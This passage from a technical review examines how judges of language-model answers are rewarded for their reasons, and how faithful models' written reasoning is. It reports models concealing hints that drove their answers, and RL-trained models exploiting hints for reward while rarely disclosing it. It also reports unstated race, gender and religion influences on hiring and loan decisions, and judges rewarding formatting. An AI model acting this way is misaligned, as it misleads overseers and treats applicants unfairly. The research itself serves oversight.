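Suppose people prefer the answer with a bulleted list 75% of the time when only one of two answers has one. A judge that favours lists is then right on 75% of those pairs. But a chatbot trained by this judge will learn to put lists in all its answers, including the bad ones. Lists then no longer indicate quality, but the judge still rewards them.

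*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two freely available judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Each was used to train a copy of the same small chatbot. The chatbot's reward rose steadily in both runs, but its average score on tests of mathematics, science, coding and conversation kept improving only when Qwen3-14B was the judge, and collapsed when RRM-32B was.

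On questions from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 59.0% of the correct verdicts by the judge RRM-32B came with reasons that missed the deciding point, compared with 40.0% for the judge Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues call this "spurious correctness". In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The judge rightly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic answer has bullet points.

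The judges also differ in size and training, so this comparison does not show that the bad reasons caused the collapse. Stronger evidence comes from training the same judge with different rewards.

### Matching human reasons one by one

In a February 2026 study, the Qwen team scored a judge by how many of the annotators' reasons also appeared in the judge's own list of reasons. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments into separate points, and another language model matches them with the judge's reasons. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each. A human point scores 0 if the judge omits it, contradicts it or mentions it only vaguely, and 1 if the judge matches it completely.

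Let s_ij be the score for human reason i and the judge's reason j. A matching π pairs up the two lists so that no reason appears twice, and the method uses the matching with the highest total. Rationale consistency is that total divided by the number of human reasons, |R_h|, averaged over N comparisons:

RC = (1/N) · Σ [ max_π Σ_{(i,j) in π} s_ij ] / |R_h|

One comparison in the study involves two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini. A user asked for adverts for a product called Tips, mentioning the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. People preferred answer B and gave four reasons:

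- Answer A never names the product.
- Answer A uses hashtags, which do not suit adverts.
- Answer A's adverts exceed 100 characters.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Both models chose B. o3 estimated the length of the adverts, identified the missing name and acknowledged B's omission, so it matched three of the four human reasons and scored 0.75. o3-mini listed as strengths B's emoji, clear labels and a heading describing the adverts as under 100 characters, which matched none of the human reasons, so it scored 0.

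Over the full set, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their accuracy was similar. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. The scores hardly changed when Wang and colleagues used a different model for the matching. The models also ranked in a similar order on a set of creative-writing comparisons with different annotators, so the measure is fairly stable.

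### Rewarding matched reasons

For training, Wang and colleagues replaced this score with average precision, the order-sensitive score described earlier. If o3's three matches come first in its list, it gets 0.75, but if two unmatched reasons come before them, it gets only (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or about 0.36. They multiplied average precision by the label reward, so a right verdict with no matched reasons gets zero reward.

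They trained two judges with GRPO on this reward and two on the label alone, with the same data and settings. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench uses hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Label only | 83.6% | 70.0% | 76.8% |
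| Qwen3-14B | Label and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Label only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Label and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% | 84.6% |

The JudgeBench scores are based on 350 pairs, so the gains there are 32 and 22 more correct verdicts. Most process rewards have produced smaller gains in content moderation.

During training, the judges received almost the same label reward whether or not their reasons were also rewarded. Rewarding reasons therefore did not help the judge fit the training labels, but it did help on new questions. One would expect this if the judge rewarded only for labels had learned shortcuts that work in the training data and fail elsewhere.

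Changes in the judges' reasons support that explanation. Rationale consistency was 0.25 before training, and it fell to 0.21 with the label-only reward but rose to 0.37 with the combined reward. The share of reasons that cited specific evidence fell from 94% to 45% with the label-only reward, as the judge made more remarks such as "Response B is more detailed". The share reached 99% with the combined reward.

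One-sided praise, which credits one answer without comparing it with the other, rose from 17.76% of reasons to 61.97% under the label-only reward and fell to 0.05% under the combined reward. The fall is partly due to GPT-5 being told to keep only the faults that people had found. Praise could seldom match anything on that list, so the combined reward discouraged it directly. The label-only reward ignored the reasons, so the rise cannot be explained this way and is better evidence of what label-only training does.

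The improvement in reasons carried over only weakly to creative writing, where rationale consistency rose from 0.239 before training to 0.253 with the combined reward. Label-only training lowered it to 0.168, so on unfamiliar material the combined reward mostly prevented a decline.

Wang and colleagues then used the judges to train a chatbot and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult requests. The chatbot scored 41.1% on creative writing before this training, 62.0% after training with the label-only judge, and 69.1% after training with the judge that was also rewarded for its reasons. On the other hard prompts, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the intervals for the last two overlap. Training with the label-only judge produced most of the improvement, and rewarding the judge for its reasons clearly added to it only in creative writing.

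### Verdicts that contradict the reasons

When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdict contradicted them in 7.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% under the product reward.

A weighted sum did even worse on this measure. With 80% of the weight on reasons and 20% on the label, the judge's verdicts contradicted its reasons in 16.5% of cases. It was still slightly more accurate than the judge trained on the product, averaging 85.5% on the two benchmarks compared with 84.6%. A sum rewards a judge separately for writing reasons like a person's and for choosing the right answer, so a judge can do well on both even if its verdicts often don't follow from its reasons.

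### Requiring the deciding reason

Lai and colleagues used a simpler yes-or-no test in their own method, R-Align, instead of counting matches. A grader decides whether the judge's rationale identified the points that decided the comparison. The judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and the grader says yes, and 0 otherwise.

Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference rationale that the grader needs. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, it merges the human annotators' comments. Other datasets record only which answer won, so Gemini receives the winner and writes a justification for it. During training, gpt-oss-120b does the grading because it is cheaper. The control judges were trained with the same data and settings, but their reward depended only on the label. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter judge's results on *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

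| Training | Right verdicts | Share of right verdicts with the wrong reasons | Verdict and reasons both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Label only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

Label-only training again improved the verdicts and worsened the reasons, though not in every case. In the 8-billion-parameter judge, the share of right verdicts with the wrong reasons fell slightly on the same benchmark, from 45.8% to 44.6%, but rose by one or two points on the other two.

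The R-Align judges were hardly more accurate than the label-only judges. Across two model sizes and three benchmarks, only one of the six differences exceeded a percentage point. But training a chatbot with the R-Align judges produced better results. Before training, the chatbot averaged 53.9% over eight tests.

| Judge used to train the chatbot | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.1% | 59.1% |
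| Label only | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| R-Align | 59.7% | 61.7% |

A chatbot trained with a label-only judge did about as well as one trained with the untrained version of that judge. With R-Align, the average score was about two points higher, though scores did not improve on every test. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the chatbot trained with the 8B R-Align judge scored 26.9%, compared with 30.3% for the label-only judge and 32.0% before it had any training. The higher averages still suggest that a judge's reasons can matter in training even when they make little difference to its accuracy on a benchmark.

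Lai and colleagues make a bolder claim based on correlations. On *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the chatbot's final average had a correlation of 0.947 with the share of comparisons on which the judge got both verdict and reasons right, and only 0.366 with the judge's accuracy. But much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B, the judge whose chatbot collapsed and whose accuracy was a very poor guide to that result. The published scores for the other six judges give correlations of about 0.90 and 0.81, so accuracy was a fairly good guide among those six.

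The references are another weakness. Gemini 3 Pro justifies a label it has already seen, so it argues for a fixed conclusion, which is what critics of ungrounded rationales complain about. Its instructions tell it to fall back on tone or formatting if it finds no important difference between the answers. Gemini 3 Pro also grades the benchmark, where its own judgments have the lowest rate of wrong reasons, 5.6% on *HelpSteer3-Preference*. People agreed well with its grading in a check of 53 cases, but they were comparing rationales with Gemini's reference, so the check could not reveal faults in the reference.

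### Checking reasons without a reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, introduced a method called DeCert that needs no reference rationale. It gives each rationale three scores between 0 and 1:

- Soundness measures whether the evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows. A conclusion cannot score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
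- Coverage measures how many of the important issues the rationale addresses. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six issues without seeing the rationale or the verdict.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

Decision support uses a fixed weight for each criterion. For general questions, correctness and following instructions count for 0.30 each, completeness for 0.25 and clarity for 0.15. If W₊ is the weight of the criteria shown to favour the chosen answer, W₋ the weight of those shown to favour the other, and W₀ the weight of those left open, the score in the simplest case is

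(1 + W₊ − W₋ − W₀) / 2

A rationale that shows the chosen answer to be better on correctness and instructions, and nothing else, scores (1 + 0.6 − 0.4)/2, or 0.6. The formula counts any criterion left open fully against the verdict, so a rationale cannot raise its score by ignoring inconvenient criteria. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on another.

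In one of the study's examples, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Answer B contains a unit conversion error and gives about five minutes. Two rationales favour A, but one also describes the five-minute result as factually correct. That rationale scores 0.23 for soundness, 0.50 for coverage, 1.00 for decision support and 0.49 overall. The other, which identifies the error, scores 0.98 overall.

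Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments per comparison, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They used the best judgments for supervised fine-tuning, then trained on pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. A judgment with the right verdict always ranked above one with the wrong verdict. When all eight verdicts were right, they paired the best rationale with the worst if their scores differed by more than 0.25. Label-only GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, but these groups supplied about 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs.

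The controls used the same comparisons but relied only on whether the verdict was correct. On JudgeBench, a judge got credit here only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so these scores are not comparable with the Qwen team's.

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Label only | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeCert | 67.0% | 42.6% |
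| Qwen3-8B | Label only | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeCert | 76.2% | 52.0% |

The JudgeBench gains are only 12 or 13 pairs each and could be due to chance, but accuracy improved for both models on both tests. DeCert also had more pairs to train on, because the controls could not use groups in which every verdict was right. The extra pairs alone are unlikely to explain the gains, though. Llama's RM-Bench accuracy in both orders was 52.9% with the usual scoring and 46.7% without the rationale pairs, but only 43.0% when Sun and colleagues ranked the judgments by the ordinary average of the three scores. The choice of better and worse rationales therefore matters, and a small change in the scoring rule can remove the benefit.

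DeCert also brought the judge's reasons closer to people's without training on human reasons. Average precision against the Qwen team's human checklists rose from 0.206 to 0.262. This is some evidence that the two methods measure a common quality, since a judge that had only learned the quirks of DeCert's scoring would be unlikely to match people better.

The issues it picks out in a comparison still differ a good deal from those people pick out. GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues humans had marked in 500 comparisons, and 32% of the issues it listed were on the human list. In tests with deliberately damaged rationales, the overall score fell noticeably for 90% of those with invented evidence but for only 67% of those with a key issue removed. It also fell for 16% to 21% of rationales after edits that should have been harmless, such as adding a true but irrelevant detail.

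*ConsistRM* (2026) rewards a judge when several of its own critiques agree in meaning, without comparing them to an outside standard. It beat ordinary reinforcement training by 1.5% on average. Agreement is a weak test of soundness because a judge that always praises bullet points would also produce consistent critiques.

### Better reasons or more information

The controls in these studies trained on the same comparisons and labels, but the judges rewarded for reasons had extra information from human comments, Gemini's rationales, or GPT-4o-mini's lists of issues. A comment that code calls a nonexistent function, for example, teaches the judge about programming as well as about giving reasons. The Qwen team's 30B judge improved from 76.2% to 95.2% on JudgeBench's code questions, where such facts would be most useful.

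As with the moderation experiments, a fairer control would train the label-only judge to predict the same comments.

### Whether human reasons are the right target

Rewarding a judge for matching human reasons favours the reasons annotators happened to write down, but two careful people can prefer the same answer for different reasons. In the advert example, the annotators took the "count limit" to mean 100 characters. If the user meant 100 words, answer A complied, because its four adverts together contain about 65 words. A judge that read the request this way could still prefer B because B names the product, but it would lose credit for not matching the annotators' reasons, even though its interpretation was reasonable.

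The method can also discard a good human reason. In another of the study's comparisons, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and one answer suggests that the user means her colleague Geoffrey Howe. An annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 dropped the remark as extraneous when it compiled the checklist. Wang and colleagues show that GPT-5 also mentioned Douglas Hurd when it acted as the judge, in the second of its four reasons. That reason matched nothing on the checklist, but the other three did match. The judge's list therefore scored 100% for rationale consistency, but the training formula would have given it (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.81. A judge trained on that score would learn to put such reasons last or leave them out.

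Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can be valid, but think this seldom matters in practice because strong models rarely fail their test. GPT-5 with extended thinking gave the wrong reasons for only 11.7% of its correct verdicts on *HelpSteer3-Preference*. This shows that strong models tend to find the same deciding points as Gemini's references, but not that people would agree on those points. In the Qwen study, the best models matched only about 40% of what people wrote, though this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well two careful people's lists would match.

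A match does not guarantee that the judge's reason is true, either. One user asked how to stop a code-conversion program from adding certain lines, and the human complaint was that an answer recommended a wrong or nonexistent option. The judge trained on labels and reasons wrote that the option exists but disables something else. Wang and colleagues counted this as a match, although the matching model only compared the two statements and could not check what the option does.

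A rationale can be sound by human standards without being faithful, even if its reasons are true and everyone accepts them. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer and has learned to list the faults that people would find in the shorter one. Whenever the longer answer is better, the judge earns the full product reward, and its reasons never contradict its verdict. Wang and colleagues say their method escapes "deceptive alignment", by which they mean right verdicts for the wrong reasons, though the term more often refers to a model that hides its goals during training. Their measurements show that the stated reasons improved, but not that the verdict came to depend on them.

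Sun and colleagues came closer to testing this. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the rationale changed too. DeCert raised the share of rationales that updated correctly from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. The rationales therefore depended on the answers and were not just stock criticisms. But a judge could describe the edited answer accurately and still choose by length, and Sun and colleagues say their results do not establish faithfulness. To find out whether the reasons affect the verdict, researchers have to change the reasons and keep the answers fixed.

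## Whether the written reasoning determines the label

Researchers have three main ways to test whether a model's reasoning affects its label. They can add something to the input that sways the label and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They can keep the input the same, cut or alter the reasoning, and see whether the label changes. Or they can show the reasoning to a reader and ask them to predict how the model would label a slightly different input.

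No single test is enough to show whether the written reasoning determines the label. For the classifier that labels any post containing "aimbot" as a violation but writes a good argument about prices and offers, changing the account's age would reveal nothing, because age does not affect its labels. Deleting the argument would leave the label at "violates", which would show that the model did not need the argument, but would not show what it used instead. A reader of the trace would wrongly expect the model to allow a post asking how to report an aimbot seller. This error would show that the trace is misleading, but not that the word "aimbot" determines the label.

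### Adding a cue to the input

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the cue test that Chua and Evans later used. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Turpin's team found models followed cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, without mentioning them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the method to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young also reports that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit such hints for reward disclosed this in under 2% of cases.

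These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the figure given earlier. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's criteria for an acknowledgement were broader, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in the meantime. Chua and Evans had measured 59% with one kind of hint.

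The choice of judge alone can change the result. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as dependent on the hint in 69.7% of cases overall. A second procedure, which accepted any trace with the right keywords and sent the rest to three other models, gave 82.6%. For hints in which a professor suggests the answer, the two figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. A trace can easily contain the word "professor" without stating that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

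Comparisons within one study are more reliable. By the main judge's count, acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. By keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final responses. If a platform shows its moderators only a short final explanation, they could therefore miss an influence that the full trace reveals.

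### Influences on decisions about people

The hints in these experiments are artificial, but the same problem occurs in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

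Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no justification that mentioned race or gender. The researchers then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning did not acknowledge a demographic factor in any of them.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such influences in hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. A language model proposes attributes that might matter and rewrites each application to strengthen or remove them. A statistical test checks whether the model being tested approves one version more often. They call an influence unverbalized if the reasoning mentions it in no more than 30% of the pairs of versions that received different decisions. They found at least one unverbalized influence in each of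 the seven models they tested.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it mentioned religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the pairs in which its decision changed.

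A judge checking for soundness might well accept both explanations, since the debt ratio is real and relevant to a loan. The inconsistency is visible only when someone compares the two traces, but a process reward normally scores one trace at a time.

Not every flipped decision is due to the attribute, because any change of wording can change the decision in a borderline case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs flip, 65 in one direction and 35 in the other. The net effect is 3 percentage points, but perhaps 70 of the flips were chance, and we have no reason to expect the reasoning to cite the attribute in those. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended attribute, although Arcuschin and colleagues used a quality check that removed 42% of the proposed attributes.

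### What an omission means

A cue can affect the label through the reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. For example, a classifier might be more likely to interpret a joke as a disguised offer when the account is new. It might then write "this joke is really a disguised offer" and label the post on that basis. The written argument led to the label, even though it omits the account's age.

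Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated the two routes by mixing questions and traces. Let x be the question, x_h the question with a hint, c the trace the model writes without the hint, and c_h the trace it writes with the hint but without mentioning it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

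indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

The indirect effect measures how the model's answer changes when it sees the original question followed by the trace it wrote under the hint's influence. With the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The traces therefore partly determined the answers, although they did not disclose the hint as the source. When the hint was a tag that revealed the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

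Zaman and Srivastava argue that many traces that omit a hint are incomplete rather than false. When they sampled 16 traces for each question with the professor hint, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B. It stayed below 50% for two Llama models, and extra samples barely raised the chance for the other kinds of hint. Their judge was poor at recognising mentions, though some of their other tests gave similar results after they excluded every trace containing the hint's words. A moderator normally sees only one trace, so an omission there can mislead the moderator even if another sample would have mentioned the hint.

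### Cutting and altering the reasoning

The simplest way to intervene on the reasoning is to stop it early and ask for the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) measured the probability of each answer after every step. It found that models typically switch from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer well before the reasoning ends, often in a single step. Later steps leave the probability of the final answer unchanged. Stopping at the switch shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. The first half of a trace may therefore be enough to determine the label, but a process reward that scores every step would also grade the second half.

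Altering the text is harder to interpret. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines traces that end with a line such as "The answer is X". In open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the answer tended to follow that line even when the line conflicted with the steps above. If a researcher corrupts the steps but leaves the last line, the answer may therefore stay the same, which doesn't prove that the model never used its reasoning. The same paper found that the models had not settled on their answers early while writing. Moderation traces often end with a sentence like "So this post violates the policy", and a fair test would have to remove it.

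### How label-only training changes the role of reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what happens to the reasoning when only the answer earns a reward. Their first measure, causal importance, uses truncation. They cut a trace of T tokens after each token in turn and make the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability, after k tokens, of the answer that the model eventually gave, and p_T its probability after the full trace. Then

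causal importance = (1/T) · Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the eventual answer and anything else. If m is the average of p_k and p_T, then

JS(p_k, p_T) = ½ · KL(p_k ‖ m) + ½ · KL(p_T ‖ m)

where KL(p ‖ m) = p · log(p/m) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

Suppose the probability of "violates" is 0.97 after the full trace. If it was 0.95 at an earlier point, the term for that point is about 0.001 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it was 0.50, the term is about 0.16 nats. A trace that stays at 0.50 for its first half and then jumps to 0.97 would score about 0.08 overall.

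Two-label classifiers tend to score lower on this measure. The probability of an open-ended maths answer can rise from near 0 to near 1, which gives a term of up to 0.69, but the probability of a label that starts at 0.50 and rises to 1 gives only 0.22. The score also depends on where in the trace the model decides. If the model writes "This is an offer" in its first few words and relies on them completely, the score is still close to zero, because almost every truncated trace contains those words.

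The second measure is sufficiency. The researchers delete the explicit answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. The researchers call this a permissive test because a trace can pass with steps missing. It would be even more permissive in moderation, where deleting the word "violates" leaves phrases such as "breaks the rules" in place. The score also does not compare GPT-4o-mini's answer with the original model's, so a trace whose reasoning supports "allowed" but whose label is "violates" could score 1.

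Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and calculations, and rewarded only correct answers in the required format. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Outcome rewards therefore did not reliably make the model depend on its reasoning, but they did not generally reduce that dependence either.

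The researchers also trained the model to answer each task directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well as reasoning, with an average difference of 5 percentage points. Where at least one measure was high, reasoning led by 18 points. Low scores therefore mostly occurred on tasks that the model could learn without written reasoning.

Training reliably improved both causal importance and sufficiency only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Hard competition mathematics shows the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. By contrast, Llama-3.2-3B's trace for one logic puzzle ended up as "reasoning process here", placeholder text from the prompt.

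Text and image classifiers often learn their tasks equally well without reasoning, so reasoning probably has low causal importance in many of them. But Yu and colleagues did not test this directly. They favoured tasks with many possible answers over binary ones, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters. Sufficiency rose on more tasks in that model than in the smaller ones, so the problem may be less severe in a large moderation model.

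### The effect of a few good examples

The starting point mattered a great deal. Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions for eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They then trained the small model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, before the usual label-only training. The table gives approximate results at the end of training.

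| Expert traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces. Label-only training can apparently preserve and strengthen useful reasoning the model already has, but often fails to discover it. In *GenCLS++*, by contrast, imitating rationales lowered the accuracy of a text classifier. The results may differ because the eight tasks with expert traces, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku, require intermediate results that are useful for a model to write down.

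### Rewarding influence and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues then added one measure or the other to the reward for a correct answer, without any expert traces. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. Copying the question into the reasoning would make the trace look self-contained, so they scored sufficiency again with restatements of the question removed, and it still improved.

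*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, reports a drawback. The group trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on those and five new kinds. They gave the extra reward only to rollouts with the right answer.

| Reward | Accuracy, familiar puzzles | Accuracy, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| Answer only | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Answer and causal importance | 32.5% | 34.2% |
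| Answer and sufficiency | 31.0% | 43.8% |

After training with the reward for causal importance, the model did worse on new puzzles than before. The researchers argue that cutting a trace removes information as well as reasoning, so the score partly measures sensitivity to missing information. They found that rewarding such scores can produce less informative traces with less exploration and self-correction. A plausible reason is that the formula gives a higher reward when the early steps reveal little about the answer and the last step reveals everything, so a model can raise its score by delaying the useful part. For their own reward, the researchers shuffle the steps instead of cutting them. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models on some cues and tests them on others.

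### Planting a wrong argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, instead placed a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. In the aimbot case, the planted text might be "The member is only discussing cheating, which the policy permits". The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas. A case counts only if the planted argument contradicts the model's usual conclusion.

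To count as faithful, a model must meet two conditions. First, its reasoning and answer must agree with each other, both with and without the planted text, or it must explain why it changed course. Second, the planted text must change either the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. A classifier that accepts the bad argument is therefore faithful if it gives the wrong answer, "allowed", and unfaithful if it returns to the right answer, "violates", without explaining why.

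Across 12 open models, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful, mostly because the model changed course after the planted argument with no mention of the change. The faithful share ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. The model that graded reasoning in *PRIME*, gpt-oss-120b, was faithful in 27.5% of cases. The average share across models was 24% in coding, 28% in mathematics and 70% in legal questions. It was about 58% on each of the three true-or-false tasks, which are the closest to moderation. Accuracy had no significant relationship with faithfulness after the researchers accounted for differences between models and tasks.

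They also compared versions of two models at different stages of training.

| Training | MiMo-7B, faithful cases | Olmo-3-7B, faithful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Both | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by more than ten points in both models. Han and colleagues suggest this happened because current rewards depend on the format and the answer but not on whether the reasoning supports the answer. However, applying reinforcement learning directly to MiMo's base model made almost no difference, so the reward cannot be the whole explanation.

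The drop may also partly reflect a useful skill, recovering from mistakes, which training for right answers could teach. This test counts a silent recovery as unfaithful. Under the published formula, a model fails even if it points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Yu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after a little imitation learning made answers depend more on the reasoning. Their result may look so different because their measure does not penalise a model for resisting a bad argument.

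### Predicting the label on a changed input

The third kind of test asks whether reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used two-label tasks, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. Another model, the predictor, saw one case with the answer given by the model under test, and guessed its answer to a similar case that differed in at most two or so details. It guessed once with the explanation and once without. The score is

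(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, they eliminate a quarter of its errors, and the score is 25%.

All 18 models tested had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model itself, not just plausible arguments for its answer. The conclusions also held when the researchers used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

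But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, its answer was to swerve into the men.

The result from Mayne and colleagues is the most encouraging evidence for classifiers, because the tasks are so similar. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that ordinary explanations gave predictors no advantage. It suggests that the results differ because Mayne and colleagues studied classification of structured data, where a case has a short list of features and an explanation can name the ones that mattered.

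An explanation can pass this test without having produced the label. Mayne and colleagues randomized whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first, and an explanation given after the answer cannot have caused it. Such an explanation can still describe the model's criteria accurately, which may be enough for a moderator who wants to know how the classifier will treat similar posts.

### Sound but unused, influential but wrong

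The keyword classifier's argument is sound even though the classifier doesn't use it, because soundness depends only on the post and the policy. Whether an argument influenced the label depends on how the model produced it, so evidence that an argument is sound is not evidence that it influenced the label, or vice versa.

In the reverse case, the written reasoning affects the label but is wrong. Suppose a classifier misreads the policy as banning any mention of a price. It writes "The post names a price, and the policy bans prices" and labels the aimbot post "violates". A reader can easily recover the label from this reasoning, and the label would change without that sentence. The same misreading would lead the classifier to remove a complaint that the game itself costs too much.

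Rewarding the model when its label is correct and its reasoning influenced that label would reinforce this misreading on every post where it happens to give the right label. A judge that checks whether the reasoning is sound would catch the misreading but not the keyword shortcut. A developer who wants reasoning that is both sound and influential has to measure soundness and influence separately.

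The two faults also cause different problems after a decision. If the member appeals, a moderator can justify the removal with the keyword classifier's argument, but nobody can tell from it that the classifier will also remove a question about reporting cheaters. The misreading cannot justify the removal, but a developer can see from it which mistake to correct.

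## Whether rewards can make reasoning faithful

A developer can find a classifier's mistakes by reading its reasoning only if the label depends on that reasoning. The fourth view is that training should reward this dependence directly. The other views favor rewarding correct labels or well-written reasoning, but neither reward ensures that the reasoning led to the label.

A reward for faithfulness would favour the classifier that misreads the policy as banning prices over the keyword classifier, which gives a good argument but doesn't use it to choose the label. A reward for soundness would favour the keyword classifier.

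A judge can assess whether reasoning is sound by reading one trace, but can't tell from that trace alone whether the label depends on the reasoning. Testing this during training requires changing something, such as the answer options or the trace itself, and checking what happens to the label. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe faithful reasoning as a relation between a model's responses to several inputs. They warn that rewarding consistency alone has trivial solutions. For example, a classifier could write "every post violates the policy" in every trace and label every post a violation. Most methods therefore also reward correct answers, as Yu and colleagues did alongside their rewards for causal importance and sufficiency.

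### Shuffling the answer options

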